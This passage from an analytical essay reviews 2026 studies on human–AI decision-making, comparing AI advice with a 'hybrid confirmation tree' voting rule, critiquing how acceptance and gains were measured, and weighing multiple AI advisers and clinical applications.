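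In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), physicians averaged 28.97 points on five cases alone and 33.62 with AI. The paper reports this as a 116.1% improvement, but it is 16%. The AI alone averaged 33.80, so there is no sign that the physicians added anything. There is still too little evidence about clinical work in general. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could pool only two studies of diagnostic accuracy. The pooled 95% interval runs from language models cutting clinicians' accuracy by more than nine-tenths to multiplying it by 33.

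The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten included experiments in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. Among experiments in which the AI explained its advice, people without this feedback fell short of the better partner by 0.31. People with feedback beat the better partner by 0.30, though that gain is uncertain. None of the experiments randomised feedback, so the difference might come from the researchers' choice of tasks.

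### A rule that keeps the answers separate

*Beyond AI advice* tests a different way of using the same AI. Berger and colleagues call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and it works like this for a question with two possible answers:

1. A person and the AI answer independently, without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

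The result is a majority vote of two people and an AI that stops as soon as two of them agree. Let $h$ be the share of cases that each person gets right and $a$ the share that the AI gets right. If their mistakes are independent, the rule's accuracy is

$$ha+h(1-a)h+(1-h)ah$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one.

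Berger and colleagues tested the rule on ten existing datasets that record people's answers both with and without AI advice. For each case, they applied the rule to the AI's answer and the answers of every possible pair of unaided people, then compared the rule's accuracy with that of people who had received advice.

| Task | People | Cases | AI's accuracy | Rule's gain over advice (points) | Cases needing a second person |
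|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 80 | 319 | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | 271 | 1,983 | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 20 | 24 | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 304 | 54 | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer (second study) | 109 | 196 | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| News headlines | 241 | 40 | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 10 | 504 | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
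| Tone of book reviews | 91 | 50 | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 11 | 504 | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 92 | 50 | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

(The AI that checked headlines scores so low partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong.)

The rule did better than advice in all ten, although the difference could be due to chance in four. Berger and colleagues put the average gain at 4.45 points. That figure effectively weights every case equally, and more than half the cases come from the rearrest data, where the gain was large. If each dataset counts equally, the average gain is 3.4 points.

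### How advice and the rule settle disagreements

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in these cases, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the rule sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people adopted its answer 20% of the time, and the second person sided with it 53% of the time. The second person made so many errors here because people tend to find the cases that an AI gets wrong difficult too.

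The table applies these rates to 100 average cases. The results are approximate because the rates are rounded averages across the datasets.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after advice | Right under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Only the person | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 | 77 |

Advice succeeds when compared with the unaided person, who gets 69 right, but fails when compared with the AI alone or the rule, which each get 77 right.

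But an advised person who always accepted the AI's answer would also get 77 right, without help from a second person. On these averages, the rule is therefore about as accurate as the AI, and its advantage is that at least one person independently reached every final answer.

The tie won't last if AI improves much faster than people do. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, the formula puts the rule's accuracy at 89%, below the AI's own accuracy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule can beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people when the AI is slightly better than each person and they make different mistakes. This gain isn't possible if people and the AI nearly always make the same mistakes.

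The rule also does poorly when unaided people are barely more accurate than chance. In Cabrera's hotel-review experiment, the formula puts the rule's accuracy at 66%, three points below what people achieved with advice. In the hotel-review task in *Beyond AI advice*, unaided people were right 51% of the time, and telling advised people the AI's accuracy was enough for them to beat the rule by six points.

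Those reviews also affect the claim that the rule usually beats advice with explanations. Berger and colleagues count 11 wins for the rule in 16 comparisons, but in three of the 11 the AI highlighted words or showed examples without giving its own answer. Without those three, the rule won eight of 13.

### Inferring acceptance from a control group

For six of the datasets, the researchers could compare each person's answers with and without advice. The other four (hotel reviews, headlines and the two sets on tone) have separate groups, so Berger and colleagues infer acceptance from the control group instead:

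$$\text{acceptance}=\frac{\text{control group's disagreement}-\text{advised group's disagreement}}{\text{control group's disagreement}}$$

If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about a case and 30% of the advised group do, the advice seems to have persuaded 10 of every 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, so acceptance is 25%. The researchers calculate this rate for each case and average the results separately for right and wrong advice.

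Like excess compliance, this measures only net movement. If the advice also drove six of the other 60 away from the advised answer, then 16 of the 40 must have accepted it, and the true acceptance rate was 40%.

Small groups cause a different error. The researchers set acceptance to zero when the advised group disagrees with the AI more than the control group does, so chance differences count only when the advised group disagrees less. Five people in the control group judged each hotel review. If five advised people also judged each review, and everyone in both groups had a 40% chance of disagreeing with the AI, the method would report about 22% acceptance for advice that had no effect. That figure includes cases where the whole control group agrees with the AI, for which the method also sets acceptance to zero.

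None of this affects the accuracy comparison, which needs only final answers. The explanation for its result, that people reject too much good advice, is less certain for these four datasets.

### A second person who never knew

Nobody in these datasets used the rule. The "second person" had answered an ordinary question without knowing that the answer would be used to settle a dispute. A doctor called in to break a tie would know that the case was difficult and might take more care. The first person might take less care, knowing that the AI would catch some mistakes.

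The rule also uses more people than advice does, averaging 1.2 to 1.5 per case instead of one. Some of its gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the answers separate. A trial could distinguish these effects by also calling in a second person whenever someone advised by the AI rejected its answer.

Berger and colleagues recommend using the best performers as tie-breakers. In their analysis, weak performers scored 17 points higher with a strong tie-breaker than with advice, and strong performers scored 5.6 points higher. But they identified the strong performers from the same unaided answers that they then used to break ties. Some people may have counted as strong because they were lucky on those cases, and the same lucky answers would then inflate the gains, so the real gains are probably smaller. Luck could have a large effect in the deepfake data, which have only about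 ten answers per person.

### Agreement among several AI advisers

Another way to get independent opinions is to ask several AIs, but the person then has to combine them. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. The researchers randomly assigned them one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right on exactly 70% of the cases. (Another 88 people had three advisers with human names and faces, which made no significant difference to accuracy.)

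Three advisers helped more than one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The researchers take this as a sign that there is a best panel size, but each group had only about 30 people, too few to show that five advisers are worse than three.

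Agreement among the AIs made a larger difference. On the income task, people who disagreed with the majority of three AIs switched to its answer 84% of the time when all three agreed and 44% when one gave a different answer. People who were right when the majority was wrong kept their answer 21% of the time when all three agreed and 60% when one gave a different answer. The pattern was the same on the other two tasks.

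Much of this is sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. These advisers were less independent, because the researchers trained them all on the same 500 cases, but people could not tell how much the advisers' mistakes overlapped. Three near-identical AIs can be worth little more than one, even though they appear to give separate opinions.

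The evidence that people felt social pressure is weaker. They rated pressure from the AI between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the ratings were no higher with five advisers than with one. In one of nine groups, people who felt more pressure followed the majority more, but with nine tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. The researchers also didn't randomise agreement, and the AIs probably agreed more often on easy cases. A better test would give everyone the same unanimous answer and tell a random half that it came from three copies of one model. If people were using agreement as information, that half should switch less often.

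### When combining answers is impractical

The rule suits questions with two answers, such as whether to biopsy a mole. The sepsis cases had many possible treatments, so a doctor and an AI would often choose differently, and a second doctor might pick a third treatment. There is no obvious way to vote on an essay or a plan for leaving a job. The rule also requires a second person, and someone asking a chatbot about a headache at midnight has no one else to call.

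Someone may have to explain even a yes-or-no answer, and a judge who has to give reasons for a ruling could hardly cite a vote. Berger and colleagues argue that the rule preserves accountability because a person always approves the final decision, but that person may not be the one responsible for the case. At the average rates above, the second person sides with the AI against the first in about 22 of every 100 cases, and is wrong in about seven of those 22. If a colleague and the AI outvoted a doctor who had examined the patient, the doctor would have to carry out a decision they disagreed with.

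Advice can also contain a fact that the person missed, which a vote would leave out. If an AI notices a drug allergy on page 40 of a patient's file, the person breaking the tie should be told, even though this makes their answer less independent. Hospitals could collect separate answers first and share the reasons only after a disagreement. That would be safer than a blind vote in such a case, but it would bring back the problem of people holding on to their first answers.

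Cases could instead be divided between the AI and doctors, so that they don't both judge every one. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists were no more accurate on average with AI help, although the AI alone outperformed 78% of them on one measure. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting the AI read the X-rays it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. This would save doctors' time, but no doctor would check the cases in which the AI was confident and wrong.
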